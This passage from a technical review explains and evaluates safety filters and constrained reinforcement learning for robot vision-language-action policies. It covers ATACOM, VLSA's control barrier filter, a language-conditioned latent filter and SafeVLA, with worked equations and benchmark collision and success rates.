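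Octo outputs only the mallet's horizontal velocity, which a separate inverse kinematics calculation converts into joint velocities. The mallet's height and the elbow's position depend on this calculation as well as on the policy, so better imitation might not have removed every violation.

Tölle and colleagues did not measure violations by the original policies, so their experiments don't show that fine-tuning made either policy violate a constraint it had previously satisfied. This seems unlikely for Octo, since there is no sign that it could play air hockey within these limits before fine-tuning. It is less clear for π0, because picking things up from tables is the most common kind of task in large robot datasets.

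Later work suggests that other policies have the same weakness. In simulated tests in *VLA-Stem* (2026), a policy that picked up a cube in 72% of trials succeeded in 3% with a static obstacle and 1% with a moving one. It collided in 88% and 93% of those trials, respectively. Building obstacle avoidance into the VLA did not reliably make it safe and could interfere with its ability to handle objects.

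### How the filter changes an action

ATACOM stands for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold". Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, developed it for robots that learn by trial and error. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, later proved when it keeps a robot safe. The filter takes the robot's state $s$ and the policy's action $a$ and computes

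$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a .$$

The last term, the tangent-space action, is the policy's own action after the filter has reshaped it. Let $\mu$ be the clearance that remains before the robot reaches a limit, so that $g(s)+\mu=0$. The constraint manifold is the set of all combinations of state and clearance that satisfy this equation. Moving along the manifold, in a direction tangent to it, means that the clearance shrinks by exactly as much as the robot approaches the limit. ATACOM restricts how fast the clearance can shrink, using a function such as

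$$\alpha(\mu)=e^{\beta\mu}-1,$$

which falls to zero as the clearance runs out. A larger $\beta$ lets the robot keep its speed until it is closer to the limit.

For a single limit and a robot whose velocity is directly controllable, the formulas reduce to a simple rule. A commanded speed $v$ toward the limit becomes

$$v_{\text{safe}}=\frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;v .$$

Tölle and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 for the Franka, with clearance measured in meters. A gripper keeps 86% of its downward speed at 10 cm above the limit, 54% at 5 cm, and about 10% at 1 cm. If π0 commands 20 cm/s downward, the gripper descends at about 17, 11 and 2 cm/s at these heights. The filter leaves sideways motion along the table unchanged, so an air hockey mallet can still move fast while its height barely varies.

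The drift compensation $a_{\text{drift}}$ accounts for changes that would happen even if the policy commanded no motion. A fixed table causes no drift for an arm with directly controlled joint velocities, but an approaching obstacle does. If an obstacle approaches the gripper at 10 cm/s, the filter with the same $\beta$ adds a retreat of 2.5 cm/s at a clearance of 10 cm and 9.9 cm/s at 1 cm. Tölle and colleagues also turned on an option that ignores drift when it increases the clearance, so that the robot doesn't follow an obstacle that is moving away.

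The error correction $a_{\text{err}}$ is zero while the robot is within its limits. When the robot crosses a limit, the correction pushes it back at a speed proportional to its distance past the limit. With a gain of 5 per second, for example, a gripper 1 cm too low gets an upward speed of 5 cm/s, which decreases as the gripper rises.

Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original design slows motion away from a limit as much as motion toward it. In the earlier example, a gripper 1 cm above the limit that tries to rise at 20 cm/s starts at only 2 cm/s. Their revised filter ignores any limit that an action would move the robot away from. In simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks, policies learned faster with this version, and violations stayed close to zero.

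### Why the filter runs faster than the policy

π0 produced actions at 15 Hz, or 15 times per second, and the filter ran at 60 Hz. For Octo the rates were 12.5 and 50 Hz. The filter has to be faster because the permitted speed depends on the current clearance, which changes between two actions of the policy. A gripper moving at 30 cm/s travels 2 cm in the time between two actions at 15 Hz. If the filter ran at the same rate, its clearance could be out of date by that much. At 60 Hz, the gripper travels only 0.5 cm between updates.

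The filter can run this fast because it needs only a few matrix operations, not a pass through a large neural network. π0 predicted chunks of 32 actions, which last about 2.1 seconds at 15 Hz. While the robot carries out a chunk, the filter keeps adjusting each action based on the measured joint positions, even between the policy's observations.

### The distance between a sphere and a box

To keep the Franka away from obstacles, Tölle and colleagues covered the critical parts of the arm with spheres and enclosed each obstacle in a box. The filter has to keep the distance between every sphere and every box positive. Let $x$ be the center of a sphere in the box's coordinates, with the origin at the box's center, $r$ the radius of the sphere and $h_i$ the length of the box along axis $i$. The published constraint is

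$$g=-\lVert \kappa x-p\rVert,\qquad \kappa=1-\frac{r}{\lVert x\rVert},\qquad p_i=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\kappa x_i,\,-\tfrac{h_i}{2},\,\tfrac{h_i}{2}\right).$$

Multiplying by $\kappa$ moves one radius from the sphere's center toward the box's center, to a point on the sphere's surface. The clip operation then finds $p$, the point of the box closest to this surface point.

For example, suppose a box is 40 cm wide and 20 cm high, and a sphere with a radius of 5 cm is centered 16 cm above the center of the box. Measured from the center of the box, the sphere's nearest surface point is at a height of 11 cm and the top of the box is at 10 cm, so the formula correctly gives a distance of 1 cm.

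The formula is less accurate near the edge of a wide box. If the same sphere moves 18 cm to the side, it is still 1 cm above the box, but the formula gives 2.7 cm, because the point on the sphere closest to the box's center is no longer the point closest to the box. If the sphere then sinks by 2 cm, it overlaps the box by 1 cm, while the formula gives a clearance of 0.9 cm. The published $g$ can also never be positive, so the error correction would not push a sphere back out of a box.

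Tölle and colleagues saw no unsafe runs with the filter on, and their software may differ from the published formula. An engineer reusing the method could instead take the distance from the sphere's center to the box and subtract the radius, which gives 1 cm and −1 cm in the two cases near the edge.

### The effect on success and speed

With the filter, all of π0's runs were safe, and its average success rate stayed about the same. The success rate rose in the fruit task because the gripper stopped hitting the table and lined up better with the fruit. The success rate fell slightly in the ball task and more in the task with up to three obstacles.

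*VLA-Stem* offers an explanation for such losses. Small corrections during a grasp can interrupt the policy's motion and make the grasp fail. A detour around a large obstacle can take the arm into positions that were rare in training, where the policy has trouble resuming the task.

Successful runs took 23 seconds on average without the filter and 25 seconds with it. The time rose most in the ball task, from 23 to 30 seconds. There the gripper had to work close to the cardboard box, where the filter slows it in both directions. In the fruit task the time fell from 26 to 24 seconds, and in the hard task it was 22 seconds either way. These averages leave out failed runs, including any in which the filter held the arm back until time ran out.

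*ActSafeGuard* (2026) objects to adding a filter after training, because a policy trained separately from its hard constraints learns as if it could take any action. It instead scales back the steps by which a VLA generates an action chunk, so that the chunk stays within the constraints, and accounts for this scaling during training. In tests with π0.5, a successor to π0, this method satisfied the constraints while preserving task success. Tölle and colleagues instead choose the matrix $B$ so that a filtered action resembles the original as closely as possible. The good average success rate of π0 supports this choice for easy scenes, but results on the hard task suggest that *ActSafeGuard*'s objection matters more in crowded ones.

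A separate filter has the advantage that it can keep enforcing safety constraints while the policy changes. Liu and colleagues trained an air hockey policy in simulation, where it scored in 87% of attempts, but on the real Kuka arm it scored in 12%. They then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on the real robot for 3,000 episodes, about 24 hours, with ATACOM as the filter throughout. After 500 episodes the policy performed worse than at the start, but by the end it scored in 71% of attempts. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero throughout, even when the policy had deteriorated.

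### What the guarantee assumes

Tölle and colleagues say ATACOM gives formal safety guarantees. The proof, by Liu and colleagues, shows that a robot that starts within its limits stays there if three conditions hold. The engineer must know how the robot's state responds to commands, every constraint must be available as a differentiable function, and a safe action must exist within the robot's speed limits at every moment. Control barrier functions, another basis for safety filters, require similar knowledge. SafeVLA fine-tunes the policy with a penalty for violations. It doesn't need such formulas when the robot runs, but it cannot guarantee that each action is safe.

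If the model of the robot is slightly wrong, the guarantee still limits the depth of a violation but no longer rules violations out. Suppose an unmodeled effect pushes the gripper down at up to 5 cm/s, and the error correction has the gain of 5 per second from the earlier example. The correction balances the push once the gripper is 1 cm too low, so the violation can reach about 1 cm.

The proof also assumes that the filter runs continuously, but a real filter runs in steps. In simulated air hockey at 50 Hz, Liu and colleagues found violations in 0.1% of training episodes even with a correct model, which they attribute mainly to the low control frequency and the motor controller's errors in following commands. If filtered Octo had the same violation rate, it would still have a 61% chance of completing the May experiment's 500 episodes without a violation.

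Moving obstacles make the conditions harder to meet. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a target among ten obstacles, each moving along a fixed path at up to half the robot's maximum speed. When the filter had the obstacles' exact velocities, the robot always reached the target without a collision. It succeeded in 93% of episodes when the velocities were estimated from noisy positions, and in 55% when the filter treated the obstacles as stationary. When the obstacles moved at up to the robot's maximum speed, it succeeded in only 90% of episodes even with exact velocities, because it sometimes had no safe way out.

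The experiments with π0 did not test this kind of scene. Three depth cameras recorded the workspace, and the image-segmentation model SAM2 can separate the objects in such images. But Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves so that the boxes would be reliable in every run. The results therefore show how well the filter works when someone has already located the obstacles correctly, but not how often it would fail because a camera missed a bottle or a person moved one.

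On the real air hockey table, Octo received images that a simulator generated from motion-capture measurements of the puck's position and velocity, so it never had to interpret a real camera image. Tölle and colleagues report reasonable performance with the constraints intact but give no success rate for the real robot.

### Moving the filter to a new arm or workspace

The same filter worked with both policies, but the researchers had to set it up separately for each robot.

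| | Franka, picking up objects | Kuka, air hockey |
|---|---|---|
| Position constraints | Workspace boundaries, a box around each obstacle | Mallet height, table edges, minimum wrist and elbow heights |
| Joint limits | Yes | Yes |
| Location of obstacles | Depth cameras and hand-drawn boxes | Known dimensions of the table |
| Rate of policy and filter | 15 and 60 Hz | 12.5 and 50 Hz |
| $\beta$ | 10 | 2 |

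The filter needs no changes when the policy is fine-tuned again for the same robot and workspace. For a new arm, an engineer has to replace the joint limits, the spheres, and the kinematic model, which gives the position of each part for any set of joint angles. Even a new gripper requires new spheres, because the filter would otherwise keep only the old gripper's outline above the table.

The filter's speed limits also need to be set carefully. Liu and colleagues gave the filter maximum speeds between 50% and 150% of the simulated arm's true limit. Limits set too high generally led to more violations than limits set too low, because the filter relied on motions the arm could not perform. Limits set too low made the arm slower and less successful at scoring. An engineer who is unsure of a new arm's limits can therefore choose low values and accept worse performance.

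Choosing $\beta$ involves a similar trade-off. With the Kuka's value of 2, a robot 5 cm from a limit keeps about 10% of its speed toward it, compared with 54% with the Franka's value of 10. A higher value interferes less with the policy but requires a faster filter, because the permitted speed changes more sharply near the limit.

For each new workspace, the filter needs new boundaries, a new table height, new boxes and correct camera positions relative to the robot. Someone also has to decide which objects count as obstacles. If the instruction is to pick up the tennis ball, the filter must let the gripper touch the ball but not the cardboard box. A later instruction to move the box requires different constraints, even though the robot and scene haven't changed.

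## Safety filters that must find obstacles by camera

The filter that protected π0 relied on boxes that researchers had drawn around the obstacles. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) automate this step in *VLSA* ("vision-language-safe action"). Their filter, which they also call AEGIS, finds an obstacle with cameras and then corrects the actions of an existing VLA without retraining it.

### From an image to an obstacle's shape

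VLSA locates the obstacle once, at the start of an episode:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, receives the robot's instruction and a camera image. The prompt tells it to name exactly one object that is most likely to get in the robot's way, preferably from a list supplied with the prompt.
2. An object detector searches the image for that name, for example "milk carton", and draws boxes around possible matches. The filter keeps the box with the highest confidence score.
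3. Two depth cameras, one of them behind the scene, measure the distance to the surfaces in the box. Software converts these measurements into a cloud of 3D points.
4. The software deletes points outside the workspace and the 20% of points farthest from the cloud's center. It then keeps the largest remaining cluster.
5. An optimization finds the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points.

A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, so the filter only has to keep two ellipsoids apart. To measure the gap, it places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and computes the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. As long as this distance is positive, the plane separates the two shapes. The filter tilts the plane as the gripper moves, because a badly placed plane makes the gap look smaller than it is.

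### The nearest allowed action

VLSA uses a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a limit written as $g(x)\le 0$, one can try $h=-g$. To qualify as a control barrier function, $h$ must also leave the robot a way out: in every state, at least one action $u$ has to satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a gain chosen by the engineer. Even if the robot always uses the full allowance, $h$ only decays exponentially. With a clearance of 10 cm and a gain of 2 per second, 1.4 cm remain after one second and 0.2 cm after two.

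The filter picks the action closest to the policy's own that meets this condition:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

If the VLA's action already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged. The filter solves a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. Hu and colleagues measured an average solve time of 0.36 milliseconds, about one forty-seventh of the time the VLA needs.

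For a gripper that moves straight toward a fixed obstacle at speed $v$, the clearance $h$ shrinks at the rate $v$, and the condition becomes $v\le\alpha h$. With a clearance of 0.10 m and a gain $\alpha$ of 2 per second, the speed limit is 0.20 m/s. If the VLA commands 0.50 m/s toward the obstacle, the filter reduces that to 0.20 m/s and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

Suppose the camera overestimates the clearance by 0.05 m, so it reports 0.10 m when only 0.05 m remains. The correct cap is 0.10 m/s, but the filter permits 0.20 m/s, twice the safe speed. The relative error grows as the gripper approaches the obstacle. At contact, the filter still computes a clearance of 0.05 m and permits 0.10 m/s.

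Because $h$ is the distance to the estimated ellipsoid, it can remain positive while the gripper knocks over the real object. Hu and colleagues plot $h$ over several tasks and treat its consistently positive values as confirmation that the filter works, but those values alone don't show that the gripper missed the real object. They prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle under the explicit assumptions that the vision-language model has picked the right object and that both ellipsoids fully enclose the real shapes.

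VLSA's gain is 10 per second, so the filter starts to slow a gripper moving at 20 cm/s only 2 cm before the limit. That leaves little margin for measurement error, apart from any spare room inside the ellipsoids.

### Collision rates with and without the filter

Hu and colleagues built the SafeLIBERO benchmark by adding obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a common set of simulated manipulation tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle close to the target object and one with it in the robot's path. A full test runs each version for 50 episodes, or 1,600 in total. An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves more than about a millimeter.

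The main policy was a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations. Objects in the original LIBERO scenes rarely get in the arm's way, so the policy had little opportunity to learn avoidance there. It probably collides because it never learned to avoid obstacles. Fine-tuning may instead have weakened an ability π0.5 already had, but nobody reports how often it collided in these scenes before fine-tuning.

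Two other groups have since rerun the filter. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) used a different vision-language model to name the obstacle. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave the filter the obstacle's correct name and used a modified definition of a collision.

| Test of VLSA's filter on π0.5 | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
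|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 81.3% | 22.2% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | 83.4% | 30.8% | 60.0% | 64.9% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% | 27.0% | 49.1% | 68.1% |

In all three tests, the filter prevented most collisions, but between a fifth and a third of episodes still had one. Preventing collisions also raised task success, because a toppled carton can fall onto the object the robot is supposed to pick up. Still, only about half of the filtered episodes ended in success without a collision (49.8% in Agarwal and Raghunathan's test and 54.4% in Wilkinson and colleagues').

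Hu and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT, another fine-tuned VLA, without the filter. It collided in 84.9% of episodes and completed the task in 22.8%. All of these figures come from simulation. In the original test, the researchers locked the gripper's orientation for every policy.

### Why collisions remain

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the vision-language model identifies the wrong object, the detector finds the wrong region, or the cleanup removes too many points. They add that parts of the arm behind the gripper, which the filter doesn't cover, occasionally hit something.

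Agarwal and Raghunathan's experiments suggest that perception is the smaller part of the problem. A filter that guarded only the gripper and used camera estimates had collisions in 31.3% of the static episodes. Using the obstacle's exact shape and position from the simulator lowered the rate to 21.9%, or only about 30% fewer collisions. Adding ellipsoids around the wrist and forearm lowered it further, to 14.4%.

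A filter that protects only the gripper can also miss collisions involving the object it holds, such as a carton that knocks over a bottle. The filter by Wilkinson and colleagues covers the whole arm with sample points and adds more points for whatever the robot is holding. Adding those points reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 23.3% to 8.8%. With them, the filter completed 55.5% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for VLSA. It sometimes kept the gripper away from the object that the VLA was trying to pick up.

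VLSA also corrects each action in a chunk separately. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the whole chunk while π0.5 is still generating it. π0.5 starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of ten actions over ten rounds. After each round, their method predicts the gripper's path and makes the smallest change that keeps the whole path clear. The next round starts from the corrected chunk, so the policy can adjust the remaining actions to fit. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) also applies the barrier condition to a whole chunk, but only after the VLA has produced it.

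This helped most on tasks with several stages, where the success rate was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for VLSA. English and colleagues' newer method had an advantage in this comparison because it took obstacle positions from the simulator, while VLSA had to find them by camera. Even with those positions, the robot collided in 17.2% of episodes.

VLSA's detours also sometimes took the gripper to positions rare in the training data, where the VLA behaved erratically. Hu and colleagues suggest training VLAs on such positions, which would mean fine-tuning the policy for the filter.

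### Filters of this kind on real arms

Agarwal and Raghunathan tested a filter that extends VLSA on an SO-101, a small tabletop arm. The arm had to carry out four placement tasks, such as putting a sugar cube into a cup, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The filter greatly reduced contacts, but the exact rates are uncertain because there were only four episodes per task in each condition.

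Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on a Franka FR3 arm with a π0.5 policy that they had fine-tuned on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of moving a banana into a bowl. On a cluttered table, the policy alone picked up the banana but hit several objects. With the filter, it completed the task without touching any of them. In another trial, the arm finished two placements while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. These are individual trials, so they show that the system can work but not how often it fails.

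The filter also needs more sensors than VLSA, which uses two depth cameras. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras feed a map of the workspace divided into 1 cm cells. The filter treats every occupied cell as an obstacle, except those occupied by the arm, the object it is holding, or the objects named in the task. So it doesn't need a vision-language model to choose one hazard.

### A filter that takes its constraint in words

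Safety involves more than distance to an ellipsoid. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a filter that receives its constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". The filter is latent, meaning it works on a neural network's internal representation of the scene instead of measured distances.

The vision-language part of π0.5 condenses two camera images, the robot's own position data and the sentence into 2,048 numbers. A safety critic, trained by reinforcement learning based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, then scores the proposed action. If the score is too low, the filter samples alternatives and executes the passing one closest to the original. If none passes, a separate policy trained only for safety supplies the action.

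The researchers tested the filter on three simulated tasks:

- In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal area without touching the objects named in the constraint.
- In Safe Wipe, it wipes dirt off a table under the same kind of constraint.
- In Stack Blocks, it stacks three or four colored blocks in a given order. At each stage the constraint names the next block, for example "grasp the red cube".

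The third task tests whether the filter follows the sentence, but a stacking order is not a physical safety constraint. In all three tasks, the proposed actions came from a hand-written controller that ignored the constraint, so the experiments don't show how the filter would work with a VLA.

Tabbara and colleagues ran 50 scenes per task. They compared the camera version with one that received the scene's exact state from the simulator.

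| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with exact state | Filter with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: episodes with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Safe Grab: task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Safe Wipe: episodes with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Safe Wipe: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Three blocks: wrong block or none grasped | 100% | 18% | 20% |
| Three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |
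| Four blocks: wrong block or none grasped | 100% | 6% | 36% |
| Four blocks: stack completed | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The unfiltered stacking results are so poor because the controller always reached for a wrong block first. The filter corrected this in most episodes, but it was much less effective at preventing collisions. In Safe Wipe, the camera version nearly stopped the robot from working and still let it collide in 72% of episodes. Even when the filter had exact information, the robot collided in almost half the episodes of both collision tasks, so better cameras would not be enough to make this filter safe.

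It is also too slow for a real robot in the tested form. Sampling and scoring the alternatives brings the total to about 220 milliseconds per step, but the controller needs an action every 50 milliseconds. The simulation pauses during this computation, whereas a real arm moving at 20 cm/s would travel more than 4 cm. Using the safety policy's action directly takes 43 milliseconds and, with camera input, led to similar collision rates but fewer completed stacks of three blocks.

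### Constraints the filter had not seen in training

Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter responds to the sentence or just avoids everything. They placed two objects in each scene and named only one as an obstacle. The controller drove the arm toward the named object in one run and toward the other object in a second run. They then repeated the test with three objects that had not appeared in the filter's training: a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box.

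| | Touched the named obstacle | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Safe Grab, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Safe Wipe, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Safe Wipe, new objects | 56% | 70% |

With familiar objects in Safe Grab, the filter clearly distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones, with a gap of 48 percentage points. With new objects, the gap shrank to 8 points and collisions with the named obstacle doubled. Tabbara and colleagues call this partial transfer. That seems generous for Safe Grab, because a robot that touches a forbidden object nearly as often as a permitted one has mostly lost the constraint.

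The filter transferred better in the stacking task. With two new colors, it still enforced the order in 82% of three-block episodes, about the same as before, but its rate with four blocks fell from 64% to 44%. When cylinders in new colors replaced two of the cubes, it enforced the order in 72% of three-block episodes.

### When the workplace changes

When someone moves a VLA with one of these filters to another workbench, the policy's weights and the filter's code stay the same, but the objects on the table and the camera positions change.

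VLSA guards a single object, so a second bottle has no protection. It may also guard the wrong object. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the vision-language model used the same plausible but incorrect phrase in 6 of 624 episodes, and the filter protected something else each time. The average collision rate was the same with corrected names, so it didn't reveal these errors. The list of likely obstacles in VLSA's prompt may have kept such errors rare, and someone would have to write a new list for a new workbench. The latent filter, by contrast, has no list of detected objects or ellipsoids for an engineer to inspect, so a poor response to a new object may become apparent only when the robot hits it.

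A filter can misplace an obstacle even when it has identified the right object. If a camera's recorded orientation is off by one degree, an obstacle one meter away appears 1.7 cm from its true position. VLSA can tolerate an error of this size fairly well. Agarwal and Raghunathan shifted the obstacle's estimated ellipsoid in a similar filter, whose typical error was 2.1 cm, and found that the filter kept 92% of its benefit with an error of 2.5 cm and 73% with 5 cm. When they instead moved the real obstacle 5 cm after the measurement, the filter kept only 28%.

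A moving obstacle is therefore a serious problem for a filter that locates obstacles only once. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested a VLSA-style filter that received the obstacle's exact outline at the start. The obstacle then moved for 1.5 seconds in a way designed to interfere with the robot. Collisions occurred in 71% of episodes, averaged over four groups of tasks, compared with 76% without a filter. A filter that located the objects again at every step reduced this to 27%. Slower movement is less harmful. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, where obstacles moved at 5 cm/s or stood still, VLSA's original filter still cut the collision rate from 66% to 36%.

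The latent filter uses new images at every step, so it doesn't depend on an old measurement. But it gets no depth data, so when the arm and a bottle overlap in the image, it has difficulty distinguishing whether they are touching or one is behind the other. Tabbara and colleagues identify this as the main cause of failure in the collision tasks. A new camera position could make such overlaps more common.

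Neither filter helps with a constraint that nobody stated. VLSA's barrier function considers only the distance between the gripper and one object, so it allows the robot to tilt a full cup or squeeze a strawberry too hard. The latent filter can accept a sentence about the cup, but it was trained only on avoiding objects and grasping blocks. It also lets the robot touch any object the sentence leaves out. Adding the constraint to the VLA's instruction is unreliable, since Tabbara and colleagues found that such additions can have little effect on the policy's actions.

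Teaching the latent filter a new type of constraint requires examples labeled as safe or unsafe. For the existing constraints, the simulator supplied exact distances, but no simple distance describes a spill. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested whether eleven vision-language models could label images in which a robot was or was not disturbing a forbidden object. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labeled 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the unsafe ones. A filter trained on its labels would learn to treat many violations as safe.

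## SafeVLA and constrained reinforcement learning during fine-tuning

Constrained reinforcement learning trains the policy itself to propose fewer unsafe actions, so a filter has less to correct. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied it to a pretrained household robot policy and compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning starting from the same policy.

SafeVLA starts from SPOC, a VLA trained to imitate shortest-path demonstrations in simulated houses. SPOC takes images from two cameras and chooses among 20 actions at each step, such as driving 20 cm forward or moving the arm by 10 cm. Shortest paths tend to pass close to corners and furniture, so the demonstrations probably included few examples of a robot keeping a generous distance from them.

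*FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned SPOC without a safety constraint, using a reward only for completing the task. It took precautions to preserve SPOC's existing skills, such as using a small learning rate, because a rate ten times larger drove the success rate on a fetching task to zero. These precautions protected the policy's skills, but the reward did not penalize collisions.

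### Five kinds of violation

Zhang and colleagues built Safety-CHORES, a benchmark with three tasks. In Safety-ObjNav the robot drives to an object, in Safety-PickUp it picks up an object already in view, and in Safety-Fetch it does both. At every step, the simulator checks for five hazards.

| Hazard | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a confined space, where it can reach few of the surrounding points on the map |
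| Blind spot | It hits an object that it saw earlier but no longer sees |
| Fragile collection | It touches and disturbs an item in a dense group of movable objects |
| Critical point | It disturbs an object in an unstable position, such as a knife on the edge of a table |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches and disturbs an object on a list of hazardous items, such as a handsaw |

To find unstable objects, the simulator gives each object a slight push, checks whether it moves farther than a set distance, and then restores the scene.

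Each violation costs 1, whatever its severity, and the cumulative cost adds up all five types over an episode of up to 600 steps.

### How the multiplier sets the price of a violation

SafeVLA treats fine-tuning as a CMDP with an expected cost $J_C$ and a limit $b$. The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost in one formula:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \Big[J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-b\big)\Big],$$

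where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $\theta$ the policy's weights. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\alpha\,\big(J_C(\theta_k)-b\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues started $\lambda$ at 0.001 and set the step size $\alpha$ to 0.035. The limit for Safety-ObjNav was about 2.32 violations per episode. With invented measurements of the cost, three updates would look like this:

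| Update | Measured cost | Multiplier before | Change | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 0.001 | +0.339 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 0.340 | +0.199 | 0.539 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.539 | −0.015 | 0.524 |

The Lagrange multiplier on the safety cost rises while the cost is above its limit of 2.32 and falls once the cost is below it. It usually rises faster than it falls, because the cost can be far above the limit but never more than 2.32 below it. A cost of 12, for example, is almost 10 over the limit. The multiplier can drop by at most 0.081 per update.

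The multiplier affects the policy through a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's average in the same situation. There is one advantage for reward, $A^r$, and one for cost, $A^c$. Training makes an action more likely if

$$\frac{A^r-\lambda A^c}{1+\lambda}$$

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Take a shortcut past a shelf with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2. After the first update in the table, the result is $(1-0.68)/1.34=0.24$, so the robot takes the shortcut more often. After the second it is $(1-1.08)/1.54=-0.05$, and the robot starts to avoid it. The division by $1+\lambda$ keeps the training steps from growing with the price.

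SafeVLA updates the policy with PPO, the same algorithm FLaRe uses. With SafeVLA's settings, changing an action's probability by more than about 10% in one update brings no further gain in PPO's objective. On Safety-ObjNav, the average cost usually fell below the limit within the first million of 15 million training steps, and the success rate kept improving afterwards.

### Results from the same initial model

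Zhang and colleagues tested the policies in simulated houses that did not appear in training, with 200 episodes for Safety-ObjNav and 172 for Safety-Fetch.

| | SPOC, before fine-tuning | FLaRe, reward only | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav: success rate | 0.430 | 0.822 | 0.865 |
| Safety-ObjNav: cumulative cost | 13.50 | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Safety-Fetch: success rate | 0.14 | 0.605 | 0.637 |
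| Safety-Fetch: cumulative cost | 13.97 | 43.36 | 8.08 |

FLaRe, which fine-tunes on reward alone, roughly doubled the success rate on Safety-ObjNav while the safety cost fell slightly. Its cost also fell on Safety-PickUp, to about 7.1, but SafeVLA reached 0.37 there with a success rate of 0.928. FLaRe raised the cost only on Safety-Fetch, where it tripled.

Before any fine-tuning, SPOC committed 13 to 14 violations per episode on both tasks in the table, so it had never learned these constraints well. SafeVLA's low costs therefore show mainly that fine-tuning can teach a constraint, and are weaker evidence about whether it can preserve one.

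In a breakdown by hazard, whose totals closely match those for Safety-ObjNav, most of the improvement came from corners and blind spots, which made up 96% of FLaRe's cost. SafeVLA cut the corner cost from 7.79 to 0.54 and the blind-spot cost from 3.73 to 1.09. Zhang and colleagues describe substantial reductions in every category, which is true relative to SPOC but not FLaRe. Contact with dangerous equipment was more frequent than under FLaRe, at 0.065 per episode against 0.020. Over 200 episodes that would be 13 contacts instead of 4, few enough that one bad episode could account for the difference. Still, a limit on total cost creates little incentive to reduce a rare hazard when avoiding corners lowers the total far more.

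### Why the cost of fetching rose

The increase from 13.97 to 43.36 on Safety-Fetch may reflect a less cautious policy, but it could also reflect one that attempts more. SPOC completed only 14% of these tasks, and a robot can't knock objects off a kitchen counter if it doesn't reach the counter.

Some of the other policies in the comparison support the second explanation. One version of SPOC learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning, but received the exact location of the target object in the image. It succeeded in 59.7% of the Fetch episodes with a cost of 40.1, almost the same as FLaRe on both measures. Another imitation-only version, without the location information, had a similar cost of 41.4 but a success rate of 13.5%, which shows that a policy can have a high cost without a high success rate.

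Other results suggest that FLaRe changed how the robot behaves when it fails a task. Its violations were concentrated in failed episodes, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success. Zhang and colleagues also gave the policies practically impossible tasks, with new goals and unfamiliar instructions, so that differences in task completion would not affect the comparison. The average cost was 71.68 for FLaRe, 14.63 for SPOC and 2.20 for SafeVLA. Much of FLaRe's cost came from repeated collisions.

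Replacing words in the instructions with synonyms raised FLaRe's cost from 12.36 to 41.48 and lowered its success rate from 0.822 to 0.570, so the extra violations again came with more failures. SPOC's cost fell slightly, from 13.50 to 11.40.

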